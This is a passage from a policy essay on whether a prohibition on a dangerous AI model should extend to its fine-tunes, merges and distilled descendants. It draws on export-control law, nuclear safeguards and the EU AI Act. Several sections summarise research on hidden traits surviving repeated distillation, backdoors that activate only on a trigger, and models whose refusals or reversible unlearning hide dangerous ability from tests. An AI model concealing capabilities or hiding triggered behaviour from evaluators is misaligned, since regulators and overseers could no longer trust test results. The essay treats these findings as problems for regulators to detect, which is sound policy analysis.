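The last row shows that lowering the false-positive rate helps far more than finding the last few descendants. But that row's false-positive rate is based on a single false alarm in 2,400 pairings. The result is also statistically consistent with a true rate of 0.23%, which would mean about 23 innocent models flagged instead of 4. The calculation also assumes that every innocent model is unrelated to the prohibited one, and siblings of that model would be flagged far more often.

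The number of false matches grows with the number of prohibited models. If the regulator compared all 10,000 models with 20 prohibited ones at a 1% false-positive rate, it would get about 2,000 false matches. A second test would remove many of them, but perhaps fewer than if the two tests' errors were independent, because two models with similar training data might falsely match on both.

Exact tests on weights largely avoid this difficulty. With a cut-off of one in ten billion, the expected number of false matches among 10,000 unrelated models is about one millionth. For ordinary fine-tuned models, getting access to the weights is therefore a bigger obstacle than the statistics.

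### A reason to inspect

Supporters of screening can reply that a positive result could be treated like a BIS red flag, as a reason to inquire rather than an accusation. A hundred false positives would then lead to a hundred requests for training records, and most innocent developers could clear themselves by producing those records.

This works well for large developers, which usually keep logs and saved copies from training. It is less fair to a student who merged some downloaded models and kept no notes. Companies may also resist, because their training data is commercially valuable and could expose them to copyright claims. As a compromise for their test, Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer disclose only part of its training record, such as the order in which Wikipedia articles appeared.

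Records can be wrong even when nobody is hiding anything. While testing their method, Kuditipudi and colleagues found strong evidence (p = 10<sup>-60</sup>) that Pythia-2.8b-deduped, a widely used research model, was trained on a different version of its dataset from the one listed in its documentation. Inspectors would therefore need to check the records against the model.

A regulator could inspect models in stages, first screening them by their answers, then requiring the developers of flagged models to submit their weights in confidence. An exact test of the weights would clear most of the unrelated models with little effort, and only the remaining developers would have to open their training records. But the test would also clear distilled students, so a regulator looking for distillation would have to skip it and go straight to the training records, where a dishonest developer could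 leave out the teacher's answers.

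## Would other states accept a rule that follows derived items?

The United States applies its derived-item rules to foreign companies without asking their governments. Most of these companies comply because they need American suppliers and customers, so their compliance is poor evidence that their governments would sign a treaty with similar rules. Those governments have objected to the rules and negotiated exemptions from them, and China has written its own version.

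### Whether goods have a nationality

International law lets a state regulate conduct on its own territory and the conduct of its nationals abroad. To regulate foreigners abroad, a state needs some other genuine connection to their conduct. Under the American rules, that connection is the origin of a part or of the technology used to make the product.

European governments rejected this argument in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to obstruct a gas pipeline from Siberia to western Europe. The administration extended US controls on oil and gas equipment to foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and to foreign companies that made equipment from American technical data. The European Communities' *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982) replied that "goods and technology do not have any nationality", and cited courts in Hong Kong and Antwerp that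 had refused to let US jurisdiction follow American goods after delivery.

The US regulations applied to some European companies because they had promised, in licensing agreements, to obey American export controls. The European Communities also objected to this, arguing that a private promise could not give a foreign state authority that international law denied it. By the same reasoning, an AI licence such as Google's terms for Gemma could not by itself give the US government jurisdiction over a Brazilian developer's model.

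The American defence rests on the protective principle, which lets a state regulate foreign conduct that threatens its security. Traditional examples are spying and counterfeiting the state's currency. The United States could not easily use this defence in 1982 because it had justified the pipeline controls on foreign policy grounds. *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law* (Voetelink, 2023) suggests that BIS may have learned from this, since it has cited national security in every recent expansion of the direct product rule.

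Voetelink agrees that an object cannot have a nationality but thinks the protective principle can justify the rules. He finds the Huawei version defensible because secret access to American telecommunications networks would be a modern form of espionage. He is more hesitant about the controls on AI chips, which he calls a big step from the traditional cases, and wants the United States to explain better why each rule is necessary.

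Dodge (2023), in *How to Criticize U.S. Extraterritorial Jurisdiction (Part II)*, finds that none of the traditional bases for jurisdiction, including the protective principle, supports the direct product rules. He leaves open whether the origin of technology might still count as a genuine connection. Customary international law depends partly on how states behave, and Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands did not protest against the 2022 chip controls the way Europe protested against U.S. controls in 1982.

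*Out of Control* (Teter, 2026) argues that whether other states would accept such a rule depends on its version. A rule limited to products that are themselves dangerous is probably lawful, but the Entity List versions could stop a French company from selling a robot vacuum cleaner to a listed Chinese computer maker. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel held in 2019 that states may define their own security interests but must do so in good faith, and may not relabel trade interests as security interests. Teter argues that the United States weakened its claim to good faith when it suspended its rule on companies half owned by listed ones in exchange for Chinese trade concessions.

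The case for jurisdiction is therefore strongest when the product itself is dangerous. A control on models that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon would fit the protective principle fairly well. The principle would not support jurisdiction over every model descended from an American one, because most of those models pose no threat.

A state that objects has no effective forum for its case. As Teter explains, the International Court of Justice could not hear it without American consent. The WTO could hear it, and China filed a complaint there about the chip controls in December 2022. But the losing side can appeal to a body that has no judges because the United States has blocked appointments.

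### Blocking laws and exemptions

Governments can also forbid their companies to obey another state's export controls. In 1982 Britain used its Protection of Trading Interests Act to order several manufacturers to ignore the American controls, and France ordered the French subsidiary of an American company to deliver its compressors. A Dutch court ordered another subsidiary, Sensor Nederland, to honour its contract for seismic equipment. President Reagan lifted the controls that November, after the allies had agreed on a common approach to trade with the Soviet Union.

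The European Union's general blocking law, adopted in 1996, prohibits European companies from complying with the foreign laws listed in its annex and allows them to recover losses that those laws cause. The annex covers US measures on Cuba and Iran, not the EAR. Under rules China issued in January 2021, its Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) can order companies not to comply with a foreign law it considers unjustified. A company that loses business because another company obeyed the foreign law can sue in a Chinese court.

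Blocking laws force companies to break one country's law or the other's. If one state tried to enforce an AI red line alone, it might order a developer to withdraw a derived model while another state ordered the developer to keep supplying it.

The United States has reduced this kind of conflict by exempting countries with controls of their own. *Sec. 4604* of the US Code, a Cold War provision, barred officials from requiring permission to re-export goods to countries that controlled those goods in cooperation with the United States. The 2022 rules on Russia exempted the European Union, Japan and other partners that had adopted similar measures. South Korea was not on the original list but gained an exemption within days, after it agreed to matching controls. The December 2024 rules on chipmaking equipment exempted more than 30 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, but not South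 Korea or Taiwan.

Companies in an exempt country answer to their own government, which removes much of the objection. But the United States still decides which countries' controls are good enough, and it can stop consulting allies. In March 2025 the new head of BIS said he would avoid time-consuming formal talks with them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Democratic Lawmakers Fear BIS Will Harm Export Controls by Cutting Consultations* (2025). Four Democratic members of Congress warned that this would make it harder to keep sensitive technology out of China.

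### China's rare-earth rules

On 9 October 2025 China announced its own derived-item rules for rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, electronics and weapons. MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) requires companies outside mainland China to get a Chinese permit before they export certain items to any third country. The first of its two lists contains 13 metals, alloys and oxides, such as dysprosium and terbium oxide. The second contains products made with such materials, namely permanent magnets, parts containing them, and sputtering targets, the blocks of material from which chipmakers deposit thin films.

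The notice has a content test and a lineage test, and it also covers listed items that originate in China.

| | United States (EAR) | China (Notice 61) |
|---|---|---|
| Content threshold | Usually more than 25% of value, or more than 10% for a few destinations; none for some items | 0.1% of value or more |
| Lineage test | Made with specified technology or software, or in a plant derived from it | Listed items made abroad with Chinese technology for mining, separating, smelting or recycling rare earths, or for making magnets |
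| Documents for the next buyer | Optional certificate | Compulsory declaration |

Suppose a Japanese company makes a $50 neodymium magnet that contains 10 cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium. The dysprosium is 0.2% of the value, so the company would need a Chinese permit to sell the magnet to a customer in Germany. Under the general American threshold, the magnet could contain up to $12.50 worth of controlled content without needing a permit.

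English versions of the lineage clause differ. The translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology appears to require both Chinese rare earths and one of the listed technologies. In the Chinese text, MOFCOM's *商务部公告 2025 第 61 号* (2025), the words "originating in China" describe the technology. Squire Patton Boggs' *China Expands Export Control on Rare Earth Minerals and More* gives the same interpretation. The clause would therefore cover an Australian refinery that used a Chinese separation process on Australian ore, even if its product contained nothing from China.

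China would in principle refuse permits for foreign military users, for companies on its control and watch lists, and for subsidiaries at least half owned by those companies. It would decide case by case on exports for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, and for AI research with potential military uses. Exporters sending items for medical emergencies or disaster relief would need no permit but would have to notify MOFCOM within ten working days.

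The declaration must state the Chinese share of the item's value and go to each new recipient. A recipient who builds the item into another product that can be used independently must also test that product against the 0.1% threshold. The American second incorporation principle lets a manufacturer ignore the content of finished components it buys. CISTEC's *中国によるレアアース関連貨物及び技術の輸出管理規制の強化について* (2025), an analysis by a Japanese export-control association, predicted that these declarations would be a considerable burden on ordinary trade.

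The content and lineage tests have never taken effect. They were due to start on 1 December 2025, but China suspended the whole notice on 7 November, after presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea. Only the clause on items originating in China had been in force, for about four weeks. The suspension was due to end on 10 November 2026, but AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that MOFCOM extended it on 9 November, until 10 January 2027. Global Trade Alert's *Government announces export controls for foreign entities on rare earths* lists 11 January as the new starting date.

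### Imitation and retaliation

The timing suggests that the Chinese notice was retaliation, since BIS had published its rule on half-owned affiliates nine days earlier. The notice also has a 50% ownership test. The two governments then suspended their measures together, and both suspensions now end on the same day. *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Washington and Beijing formalised the extension before an expected meeting between their presidents.

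But China had prepared the legal basis a year earlier. Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* traces the notice to Article 49 of China's October 2024 export control regulations, which it considers modelled on the US direct product rule. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) describes the notice as MOFCOM's first detailed account of how it would use this power. MOFCOM said it acted because foreign companies had passed Chinese rare earths on to military users, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *China Expands Export Control*. *中国出口管制新规要点解析* (2025), by the Chinese law firm Han Kun, sees the measures as both a response to Washington and a further step in building China's own export control system.

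Both explanations seem right. China adopted the legal design before the autumn 2025 dispute and then used it as leverage. One of its wider claims also still applies under the truce. Pillsbury's *China Suspends Export Controls* lists a December 2024 notice as still valid. The notice bans exports of dual-use items to US military users, and in it China threatens to hold accountable anyone, in any country, who passes on Chinese items in breach of the ban. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that the ban remained in place in November 2026.

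This kind of rule has therefore spread, but as a weapon for states that control something others need. China could apply it to AI. Developers around the world build on Alibaba's Qwen models, and a Chinese rule based on Notice 61 could require an American start-up to get MOFCOM's permission before exporting a fine-tuned version. The US government would surely object that a model trained further in California is not Chinese, but it would then have trouble defending its own claim to control American models fine-tuned in Shanghai.

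### Obligations that follow uranium

Nuclear trade has a derived-item rule that states accept in advance. Before supplying uranium, countries such as Australia and Canada sign an agreement with the buyer's government. The buyer typically promises to use the material only for peaceful purposes, keep it under international inspection, and ask permission before passing it on, enriching it to 20% or more, or reprocessing it to extract plutonium. These promises, called obligations, cover both the uranium and what the buyer makes from it. Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act requires similar guarantees for material "produced through the use of" American nuclear material and equipment.

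Uranium atoms from different mines can't be told apart once a plant mixes them, so operators track obligations in their accounts. Under the equivalence principle, a plant that mixes Australian uranium with other uranium can assign the Australian obligation to an equal quantity of the same kind and quality. It cannot move an obligation from enriched uranium to natural uranium, which is less useful for weapons. Under the proportionality principle, material produced from a mixture carries obligations in the same proportions as the mixture did.

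Suppose a European power company sends 60 tonnes of Australian and 40 tonnes of Canadian natural uranium to an enrichment plant. The plant raises the share of uranium-235 from 0.711% to 4.5% in the product and leaves 0.25% in the waste, so it needs (4.5 − 0.25) ÷ (0.711 − 0.25) = 9.2 tonnes of natural uranium for each tonne of product. The company then uses the product as reactor fuel, and about 1% of the fuel becomes plutonium.

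| Material | Total | Australian obligation | Canadian obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 100 t | 60 t | 40 t |
| Enriched uranium | 10.8 t | 6.5 t | 4.3 t |
| Depleted uranium left over | 89.2 t | 53.5 t | 35.7 t |
| Plutonium in the spent fuel | 108 kg | 65 kg | 43 kg |

The company would need Australia's permission to extract the 65 kilograms of plutonium, although the uranium Australia sold contained none. This combines the two ideas in export law by using content to determine the share and lineage to extend it to plutonium. Several countries can also have rights over the same material. If the enrichment plant were in the United States, all the enriched uranium could carry an American obligation as well, so the obligations would add up to more than 100%.

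Under this system, a buyer cannot escape the obligations by mixing uranium, and the total quantity under obligation doesn't shrink. Opponents of uranium exports have rightly called the system an accounting fiction, since nobody knows whose atoms are in a given fuel rod, but it works without that knowledge.

The system's best-known failure occurred despite the recipient's consent. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. India had promised to use the reactor and the heavy water only for peaceful purposes, and it described the test as a peaceful explosion.

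Supplier countries responded with common guidelines, published in 1978, that also cover copied technology. A country that buys an enrichment or reprocessing plant has to accept inspections at any plant of the same type that it builds during an agreed period, whether or not anyone can prove it copied the design. This is perhaps the closest nuclear parallel to distillation. States could agree to presume, for a set period, that a model trained by a company with extensive access to a prohibited model had learned from it.

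### When safeguards end

Most states that have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty accept inspections, called safeguards, under agreements based on INFCIRC/153, a 1972 text of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). These safeguards cover all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities, whatever its origin. Suppliers' obligations apply in addition to them.

Under paragraph 11, safeguards end when the IAEA determines that the material has been consumed, diluted until it is no longer usable for any relevant nuclear activity, or made "practicably irrecoverable". There is no percentage threshold, so a small concentration of plutonium in waste can stay under safeguards if someone could realistically extract it, while uranium in a ceramic glaze may leave the system. A state that thinks recovering material from waste is impractical for the time being must consult the IAEA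 about how to safeguard the waste.

INFCIRC/153 also allows exemptions for small quantities, such as a gram or less of fissile material in a measuring instrument. If a state later processes or stores exempt material together with safeguarded material, safeguards apply to the exempt material again.

For a model, "practicably irrecoverable" would be a better test than a percentage, because it depends on whether anyone could get the dangerous capability back. But while IAEA inspectors can rely on chemistry that changes slowly, the next fine-tuning technique could change whether an AI capability is recoverable, and researchers have already recovered knowledge that developers thought they had removed.

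### Copies without custodians

Nuclear accounting depends on conservation of matter. A plant that receives 100 tonnes of uranium cannot ship 200, and inspectors can compare its records with what they weigh. Copying a model takes almost no resources and leaves the original intact. If a developer merged a prohibited model with a harmless one in a 60:40 mixture and published the result, someone could record a 60% obligation on it. But a thousand people could then each copy it, and every copy would have all the capability that survived the merge. The obligation would not measure how much dangerous capability existed in the world.

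Using a model does not consume it either. Uranium fuel eventually becomes waste that may leave the system, but a model can produce answers for years without changing.

Safeguards also require someone to hold the material and account for it. Under INFCIRC/153, each state runs a national accounting system, and plant operators report what they hold. Something similar could work for the unpublished weights of a frontier model, which a few companies keep in a few data centres, but tracking would have to begin before publication. It would not work for DeepSeek-R1, because nobody has a list of who downloaded the published weights. A state could promise to stop its companies from selling models derived from R1, but it could not account for every copy on its territory.

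Unequal treatment would be a harder problem than accounting. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five states to keep nuclear weapons, while the others were promised access to peaceful nuclear technology and eventual disarmament by the five. Many of them complain that the five have not kept their promise to disarm. A derived-item rule for AI could create a similar division. Most countries have no company that trains frontier models, so their developers fine-tune or distil other companies' models. The rule would mainly regulate these developers, while a leading laboratory that trains from scratch would not have to account for its models' ancestry.

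These countries could reasonably suspect that a rule presented as safety policy protects the leaders' market position. The American campaign against distillation has probably strengthened that suspicion, because its main complaint is that Chinese companies have taken valuable capabilities, whether or not those capabilities are dangerous. Offering access to safe models, or help with testing, might make the bargain fairer, as access to reactors did for nuclear trade.

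### Derived models in draft agreements and laws

Negotiators have little treaty language to start from. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, covers "activities within the lifecycle of artificial intelligence systems" but has no provision on models derived from other models. The 2025 draft agreement to prevent superintelligence would apply its computation limits to both fine-tuning and distillation, but it has no general rule prohibiting models distilled from a prohibited model.

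Domestic and European law offer more useful wording. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its definition of frontier models included a model "produced by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model", if the distilled model cost more than $5 million in computation. The act defined knowledge distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. Like Google's Gemma terms, this definition combines a lineage test with a condition on the result, but it does not include purpose. The legislature later agreed to amend the act, so the wording is more useful as an example of how to draft a distillation clause than as a guide to what developers must now do.

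California's SB 53, also from 2025, counts the computation used for "subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" towards its threshold for frontier models. A recital to the European Union's AI Act similarly includes "pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning" in the computation used to train a model.

The AI Act is the best evidence that many states can accept rules for modified models, because it applies in all 27 EU member states. It also avoids the objection to rules based on origin, because it covers a model when a company places it on the EU market, regardless of where it or the models it derives from were made. A foreign developer that dislikes the rule can stay out of that market, although this is hardly a realistic option for many companies.

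### One prohibition for every state

A red line that bound every state equally would remove the legal objection raised in 1982. Each government would apply the prohibition on its own territory and to its own nationals, and no government would claim authority over a foreign model because of where its parent came from. A model's descent could still be a reason to inspect it, but the developer's own government would carry out the inspection, under rules it had accepted.

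The Chemical Weapons Convention is a rough precedent for a rule that follows derived items. Its definition of toxic chemicals covers them "regardless of their origin or of their method of production", so a member state cannot excuse a nerve agent by showing that it invented the process itself. Members may not trade certain listed chemicals with states outside the convention, but they agreed to exempt mixtures with no more than 1% of the more dangerous ones or 10% of the others.

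That precedent also suggests how members could respond to states that refuse to join. A treaty cannot bind those states without their consent, so a developer could move to one of them to distil a prohibited model. Members could still bar the resulting model from their own markets and data centres, which is an ordinary use of territorial jurisdiction. They could do little to stop someone from downloading the model and running it at home.

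A rule worded identically for every state would still burden smaller states more. The first models to cross a red line would probably be American or Chinese, and their developers could afford lawyers and testing that a small company in Kenya could not. Smaller states might accept this if the duties on ordinary derived models were light and the agreement prohibited the leading states' models on the same terms. They would have much less reason to sign if a laboratory could keep a dangerous model for its own use while other countries had to prove that their models were not derived from it.

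## Where should derivation stop counting?

Anyone can build another model from a derived one, so a rule that covers a prohibited model's descendants needs a cutoff. Export law uses various cutoffs, such as a 25% share of value or a finished component that another manufacturer buys. Nuclear safeguards end once nobody could practicably recover the material. The drafters of an AI red line would have at least six options for where to set the cutoff.

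### Six stopping rules

The strictest option is never to stop counting, so that the prohibition covers every descendant. Nobody could escape the rule by adding another round of fine-tuning, and officials would not have to argue about thresholds. But text written by popular models is widespread online, and developers train new models on text from the internet. If a widely used model turned out to cross a red line, the rule could soon prohibit nearly every new language model.

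Drafters could instead cover only models made directly from the prohibited one. This rule is easier to obey, because developers usually know which model they started from but often don't know which one their supplier started from. It is also easy to evade, since a developer can make a throwaway model from the prohibited one and then build the final model from that.

Some evidence suggests that traits can outlast a single generation. In August, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) suggested investigating whether hidden traits persist through repeated distillation, and a month later Vo, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion weights to prefer owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and trained a fresh copy of the same base model on those numbers. Each student then wrote the numbers used to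 train the next, for ten generations. When asked to choose an animal, the original teachers always mentioned owls. First-generation students did so in 55.6% of their answers and tenth-generation students in 21.1%, while the untouched base model never did in 300 answers.

A preference for owls is harmless, and every student started from the same base model as its teacher, which makes this kind of transfer much easier. The researchers also chose two of their three chains because those teachers produced plenty of usable data. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about knowledge of weapons, but it is a reason not to assume that descent stops mattering after one step.

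A threshold for the share of content or computation gives developers a number they can calculate in advance, but small shares can have large effects. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where tainted training data had little effect by itself but produced a hidden behaviour once they added clean data of a similar kind, even though this lowered the tainted share. These were shares of training data, so the result does not predict what happens when someone merges weights.

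Drafters could also combine lineage with a behaviour test. The agreement would cover all descendants of a prohibited model but prohibit only those that still crossed the red line. This would spare harmless descendants, but regulators would need both evidence of ancestry and a good test. A behaviour test alone requires no evidence of ancestry and treats identical models the same way, but a model can pass the test and still be dangerous.

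Finally, the rule could depend on what the developer knew or intended, as much of criminal law does. Such a rule would not punish a student who downloaded a mislabelled file. But a developer's ignorance does not make a model safer, and the rule would give developers a reason not to ask where their models came from. BIS's broad definition of knowledge would help with deliberate ignorance but not with honest mistakes.

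### One family under six rules

Suppose a developer fine-tunes an open base model until it can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The red line prohibits the fine-tuned model, R, but not the base model. Other developers then make five models with some connection to R.

| Model | How its developer made it | Dangerous? | Did the developer know about R? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | Low-rank fine-tuning of R for customer service | Yes | No, R had been renamed |
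| Merge | 20% R and 80% a permitted fine-tune of the same base | No | Yes |
| First student | Training on R's answers to biology questions | Yes | Yes |
| Second student | Training on the first student's answers, then on refusals | Yes, once someone removes the refusals | No |
| Web model | Training from scratch on web text, 0.1% of it written by R | No | No |

The next table gives each rule's result. The share rule prohibits models with more than 25% of R in their weights. When used alone, the behaviour test is a standard set of questions, and the second student passes by refusing to answer them. Under the combined rule, regulators know each model's ancestry and test descendants more rigorously, including by trying to remove their refusals.

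| Does the rule prohibit the model? | Fine-tune | Merge | First student | Second student | Web model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stop | Yes | Yes, wrongly | Yes | Yes | Yes, wrongly |
| One generation | Yes | Yes, wrongly | Yes | No, wrongly | Yes, wrongly |
| Share of content | Yes | No | No, wrongly | No, wrongly | No |
| Lineage plus behaviour test | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Behaviour test alone | Yes | No | Yes | No, wrongly | No |
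| Developer's knowledge | No, wrongly | Yes, wrongly | Yes | No, wrongly | No |

The one-generation rule covers the harmless web model, whose developer trained directly on R's text, but not the dangerous second student. The share rule covers neither student because neither contains any of R's weights. A rule based on the share of training computation would not cover them either, unless it counted the teacher's training towards the student's total.

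Counting the text itself would not help much. If the web model's developer used 15 trillion tokens, 0.1% of that is 15 billion tokens of R's text. The first student's developer might have needed only 10 million, 1,500 times fewer. The web model is harmless in this example because R's text on the web is mostly recipes and cover letters, whereas the first student's developer deliberately collected biology text.

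The combined rule makes no mistakes here, but partly because of the assumptions. No test of weights could show that the second student descends from R, so if the records were missing, regulators would fall back on the standard questions and miss it. The rule would also miss an equally dangerous model that someone trained from scratch without R. The merge might not be harmless, because in Zhou and Rodolà's experiments, mixing in a harmless adapter removed broad misbehaviour sooner than it removed the narrow harm caused by the original training.

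### The European Union's one-third guideline

The European Union has an official threshold for modified models, but it only determines when someone who modifies another's general-purpose model also becomes a "provider" under the AI Act. Providers have duties such as documenting the model and having a copyright policy. The act itself does not specify when a modifier becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

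Suppose R's base has 70 billion weights and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took:

6 × (7 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

The threshold is a third of this, or 2.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, enough to train the whole model on another 5 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning the base on 100 million tokens would take R's developer 4.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. The developer who gave the model its dangerous ability would therefore not normally become its provider. The Commission could still argue that the change in capabilities was significant, since the one-third figure is only indicative.

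A modifier who does not know the original's training computation and cannot estimate it uses a fixed figure. For models with systemic risk, this is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and for other general-purpose models it is a third of 10<sup>23</sup>. For R's base, the fixed figure would be about 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup>, about 63 times lower than a third of the base's actual training computation. The systemic-risk figure may also be out of date. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold, which dates from 2023, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so.

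The European Commission (2025) accepts that few modifications may currently meet the one-third criterion and calls it "primarily forward-looking". An original provider's model, however, remains the same model no matter how much the provider changes it after the main pre-training run. For the systemic-risk threshold, the guidelines count the training of all the models that went into a merged model. They also count the computation used to generate a student model's unpublished training data, but not the teacher's own training. BIS's 2025 rule did count the teacher's training if the teacher's weights were unpublished.

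The one-third threshold determines who is responsible for a model, not whether a prohibition applies to it. Even above the threshold, the new provider has to document only the modification and its training data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The act's prohibitions, set out in Article 5, apply to all AI systems regardless of when they reached the market (European Commission, 2025). For example, Article 5 generally bans systems that infer employees' emotions at work, and an employer could not defend such a system by showing that its fine-tuning had used less than a third of the original computation.

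Responsibility can also move when an AI system's purpose changes. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that someone who turns a system into a high-risk one may become its new provider. The act does not clearly define a model, however, and *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds that this leaves it uncertain whether certain modified models are regulated. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

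### Measuring whether a model has changed

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that computation alone is a poor test because even minimal fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour substantially. They would keep the one-third threshold but add a structured review of what could go wrong. Under that review, a company that did no training would probably still become a provider if it connected a model to the files of a nuclear oversight agency, but probably not if it connected the model to its own ordinary archives. They also consider treating every fine-tune as substantial until tests show otherwise, which they think fits the act's concern with risk but asks too much of small companies.

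A study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, finds no objective point at which an altered model becomes a new one. It suggests comparing the two models' behaviour directly. Testers would score both in four broad areas of ability and add up the differences:

Distance = Σ |original score − altered score|

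If the original model scores 5, 4, 4 and 3 and the altered model scores 5, 4, 3 and 3, the distance between them is 1. Policymakers would have to decide what distance makes a model new. Computation, cost and the amount of data could serve as simpler substitutes, but only after experiments showed that they predict changes in behaviour.

For a red line, the distance could be misleading in both directions. If R matched its permitted base in all four areas and differed only in its ability to help with weapons, it would count as the same model. A descendant of R that had become much better at everything else would count as new even if it could still help with weapons. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that broad scores miss narrow changes, which testers could look for by comparing answers to individual questions in one field. But a regulator enforcing a red line mainly needs to know whether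 the model still has the prohibited ability, not how far it has moved from its base.

### When the weights are already public

Under American export law, publishing technology or software usually frees it from control. Section 734.7 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations excludes unclassified technology and software that anyone has made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting a file on an open website counts as publication, as does presenting it at a conference that the interested public can attend. If R's American developer published R's weights, fine-tuning them would not bring a company in Kenya under US jurisdiction.

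The wording leaves some doubt about licences like Google's older Gemma terms, which make anyone who redistributes the model pass on its restrictions. One could argue that this requirement limits dissemination, or that it only limits use.

The two exceptions both concern software or technology that does something when a machine runs it. Under the first, published encryption software can remain subject to the EAR unless it meets certain conditions. A printed book of encryption source code is outside the EAR, but the same code in electronic form may not be. Under the second, if someone posts a file that is ready to load into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool to make a gun, or its frame or receiver, the file remains subject to the EAR.

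The firearm exception is a useful precedent for model weights because it distinguishes a file that a machine can use immediately from general information about how guns work. Published weights are closer to such a file, since anyone with suitable hardware can run them, while a research paper about training is closer to general information. Drafters could use the same distinction to keep a prohibited model subject to export controls after publication without restricting research papers about it. But the exception is narrow, and BIS has never made a similar one for models.

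After R's weights are published, a red line could still prohibit conduct, but it could not keep the weights from spreading. States could forbid companies to host R, sell access to it or build products on it, and could extend the ban to its dangerous descendants. This would affect most ordinary users, who reach models through a few large websites and cloud companies. Private copies would remain, and a determined group could still run one.

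The AI Act already partly takes this approach. Its exemptions for free and open-source models do not apply to models with systemic risk, so publishing the weights of such a model does not release the provider from its duties. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to require a provider to recall a model from the market. For a published model, that would presumably mean taking down the official copies.

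Publication also means that many descendants will predate the prohibition. The AI Act gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. Under the Commission's guidelines, they do not have to retrain those models or remove knowledge from them where this is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden. A red line could be as lenient about paperwork, but not sensibly about a model that can still help someone make a weapon.

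### What ancestry adds to a behaviour test

If a test could reliably detect a prohibited behaviour, ancestry would add little. Regulators would test every sufficiently capable model and prohibit those that failed, whoever made them and whether or not they had a prohibited ancestor. A model that passed would be safe even if it was derived from R. The argument for ancestry therefore depends on how often tests give wrong results and whether knowing a model's ancestry helps when they do.

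Tests sometimes fail because some behaviours appear only in certain conditions. Vo and colleagues trained their students with the model's default system prompt. When they removed it, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls in 180 answers, although the original teachers still did in 75% to 87% of theirs. Clarke and colleagues' models misbehaved mainly when the prompt contained a particular trigger. A tester who did not know which conditions to try would probably find nothing.

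Because Vo and colleagues knew the ancestor, they could also compare the models' internal activity. The students' activity differed from the base model's in the same direction as the owl-loving teachers' did. This held on every question, even when the system prompt was removed and the answers didn't mention owls. When the researchers added the difference between a tenth-generation student and the base model to an unmodified copy of the base model, that copy mentioned owls in about 19% of its answers without a system prompt, so the trait was still there in some form.

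The first of these measurements required the original teachers. A regulator with R and its base could look for R's particular traces in a suspected descendant, but a regulator with only the descendant would have nothing to compare it with. The method also detects a known trait, and the researchers tested it only on models with the same base. Egan and colleagues think the main threat comes from traits that nobody has specified or tested for, and they offer a method for identifying a transmitted trait without knowing it in advance.

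Tests also miss capabilities that a model has but does not readily show. Refusals can hide knowledge, and so can unlearning that a little fine-tuning reverses. Ancestry changes how far a regulator should trust a clean result. Suppose a test never raises a false alarm but misses 30% of dangerous models. If p is the share of dangerous models in the group being tested, the chance that a model is dangerous after passing is:

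Remaining risk = 0.3p ÷ (0.3p + 1 − p)

If 40% of R's known descendants are dangerous, a descendant that passes the test still has a 17% chance of being dangerous. If only 0.1% of models in general are dangerous, an ordinary model that passes has a 0.03% chance. Passing a second test that missed 10% of dangerous models, independently of the first, would reduce the descendant's risk to about 2%. These figures are invented, but they show why a regulator might reasonably require more testing of R's descendants than of other models.

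Supporters of a pure behaviour test can reasonably reply that ancestry is only one predictor of danger, and that others may be better or easier to check. A model's scores on ordinary biology questions, for example, might predict its ability to help with a weapon better than its ancestry does. Nobody seems to have measured how much ancestry adds to the prediction once those scores are known, and the case for a lineage rule depends heavily on the answer.

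A register of descendants would be useful for early warning even if regulators had a better test. Researchers might discover R's dangerous ability a year after its release, perhaps with a technique that did not exist when regulators first tested it. The register would make it possible to warn the affected developers at once, much as a car maker uses its records to recall cars with a faulty brake. A dangerous descendant would also be a reason to test its parent and siblings again. Hacker and Holweg recommend keeping the original version of a modified model so that testers can find out whether a harmful answer came from the original or the modification. They also propose a public database of models and modifications.

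### The cost to harmless descendants

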